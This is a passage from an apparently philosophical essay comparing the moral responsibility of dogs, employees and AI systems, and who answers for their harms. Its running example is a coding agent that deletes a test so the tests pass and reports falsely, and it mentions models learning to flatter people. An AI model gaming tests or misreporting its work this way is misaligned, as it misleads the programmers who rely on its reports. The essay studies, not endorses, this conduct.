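The employee is blameworthy under every theory, and the thermostat under none. The dog is responsible only under the moral influence theory, as Campbell said it would be. Baďurová does think people can call a dog "guilty and blameworthy" for stealing a sandwich, though its moral agency is on a lower level than a person's. But an owner who calls the dog guilty may only mean that this dog, not another, ate the sandwich.

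Most verdicts on the coding agent are conditional, because philosophers disagree about the facts as well as about what responsibility requires. Two of them could accept the same theory of responsibility and still reach opposite verdicts because one thinks the system has desires and the other doesn't. Disagreements about the dog are largely about what responsibility requires, since people know a good deal about what dogs want and how they learn.

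Experiments can settle some of this. On Vargas's theory, it matters whether the coding agent would have left the test alone in enough similar situations. Researchers could run the task many times and count how often the agent leaves the test alone, then change the details to find out what it responds to. If it keeps tests that check whether a medical device gives the right dose but deletes tests that check the color of a button, that would suggest it responds to some extent to what is at stake. If it keeps only the tests in files marked "do not delete", it is more like a dog that has learned to stay away from tables.

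Altehenger and colleagues would probably treat the coding agent like Tesber, the ruthless taxi. If it wants tests to pass but has no desire to be honest, and its developers could easily have given it that desire, its lack of concern for honesty explains the deletion. Rowlands would ask whether the agent understood that the programmer would rely on a false report. Many systems could explain this well if asked. The employee could also explain why stealing is wrong, and nobody takes her explanation as an excuse. If the coding agent understands its explanation as she understands hers, its ability to explain strengthens the case for blaming it.

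Trained animals and AI systems also differ under Behdadi's distinction between claimants and defendants. The coding agent can answer the programmer's complaint by admitting the deletion, apologizing and restoring the test. But it may have no complaints of its own, even if the programmer is rude to it. That would make it almost the reverse of a dog that is mostly a claimant, because people could call the agent to account but could hardly wrong it. Many people would find such a participant strange and might doubt that it was participating at all.

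The dog and the coding agent therefore have little in common beyond falling short of the employee. Both can cause harm, and both can change when someone corrects them. But someone deciding how to treat the coding agent would learn little from hearing that it is in the same category as a dog. She would still have to find out whether it can suffer, understands what she tells it, and will act on that understanding.

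### Who answers for the harm

Dogs and AI systems still seem alike in that other people answer for what they do. Under an old common-law rule, an owner who knew that his dog was dangerous had to pay for its next bite, however carefully he had kept it. Many American states go further and make owners pay for most first bites as well. Lawyers call this strict liability because the victim doesn't have to show that the owner did anything wrong. An owner can also be to blame. Delon remarks that parents can be blameworthy for what happens to their children and their dogs.

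Other people answer for employees, as they do for dogs and AI systems. If a waiter carelessly spills boiling soup on a customer, the restaurant usually has to compensate her. But the waiter answers for it too. He may owe her an apology and lose his job, and if he spilled the soup on purpose, he may go to prison. So having someone else who pays doesn't distinguish dogs and AI systems from persons. If anything does, it is that nobody can also hold the dog or the AI system itself to account.

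Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, warn against drawing conclusions about robots from the treatment of animals. According to the University of Bergen's summary, they concede that animals and robots can both learn from training, that people become attached to both, and that both can help or harm people. But animals suffer and robots don't, so they think the comparison is misleading about the moral status of humanlike robots, legal liability, and whether the way people treat robots affects how they treat each other.

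Their argument is strongest on moral status. If a robot can't suffer, kicking it doesn't wrong it the way kicking a dog wrongs the dog. If some future AI system could suffer, though, the same argument would support comparing it with animals. Suffering seems less relevant to liability, since the postman's injuries cost the same whether or not whatever bit him has feelings. The third matter is mostly for psychologists, who would have to find out whether people who kick robots become more likely to kick dogs or other people.

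Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), a blog that defends the comparison against Johnson and Verdicchio, gives the example of a sheepdog that is both a family pet and a farmyard helper, and so has something in common with a companion robot. It also notes that people treat animals very differently, slaughtering some and protecting others. Comparing a robot to an animal therefore tells us little unless we specify which animal and in what respect they are alike.

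For liability, a more important difference is that developers make AI systems, while nobody makes a dog in that sense. *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (Sullins, 2006) compares robots to guide dogs and calls domesticated dogs a technology that people have bred for their own purposes. The trainer, dog and blind person correspond to the programmer, robot and user. People praise both the trainer and the dog for the dog's good work, and Sullins thinks a robot's programmers are likewise only partly responsible, much as parents are only one influence on their children's moral decisions.

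Balogh (2019) replies that a dog has dispositions before anyone trains it, whereas people engineer a machine's behavior. A trainer who takes on a nervous young dog has to work with the temperament it already has, but if a robot is nervous, only its developers are to blame. Deborah Johnson made a similar point in 2006, writing that computer systems would always be "the products (direct or indirect) of human behavior".

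Language models don't fit this contrast neatly. Much of what a model is inclined to do comes from billions of sentences that its developers didn't write and mostly haven't read, so the later stages of training are a little like working with an animal that already has a temperament. A model may have picked up from this text a habit of flattering people, much as a terrier inherits a habit of digging. But developers choose which text to use and can filter it or start again with a different selection, while a trainer can't remake her dog from the beginning.

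Developers may also say that nobody could have predicted what a learning system would do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers and operators of such machines can't fairly be held responsible for behavior they are in principle unable to foresee. If the machine isn't responsible either, there is a "responsibility gap", a wrong for which nobody is to blame. Behdadi and Munthe discuss proposals for people to agree in advance to take on responsibility. They point out that if blame depends on desert, and the machine is a moral agent that deserves the blame, no person can take it over by agreement.

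Dog owners have faced a similar gap in blame for centuries. Nobody may be to blame when a gentle old dog bites a child for the first time, but a court can still decide who pays. An AI company could likewise have to compensate the victims of a harm it could not have foreseen. Compensation would not close the gap in blame, and whether that matters depends on whether every serious harm needs someone to blame. But having to pay would give the company a reason to look for dangers in advance, which is what a forward-looking theorist mainly wants.

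In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) ask whether a system that changes its own programming could become so independent that its original designer is no longer responsible for what it does. Behdadi and Munthe quote their answer that such independence does not relieve the designer of responsibility, because the designer's constraints strongly influence how the system develops. The comparison with parents supports this, since parents stop being responsible for what their daughter does when she grows up because she can then take responsibility herself. If an AI system never reaches that point, its designer cannot pass responsibility to it, however independent it becomes.

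On the whole, a developer is more responsible for an AI system than a trainer is for a dog. The developer has more choice over what the learner is like, can test it thousands of times before anyone else uses it, and can correct every copy at once. But the people who use the system are also partly responsible. The programmer who told the coding agent to get every test to pass, gave it permission to delete files and never checked its work is rather like a dog owner who leaves chops on a low table and goes out.

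Blame depends partly on what the owner or developer knew. If the coding agent had never deleted a test before, its developer might be like the owner of a gentle dog that bites for the first time. If the developer had watched it delete tests in trials and sold it without a warning, he would be more like an owner who has seen his dog bite and lets it run loose in the park.
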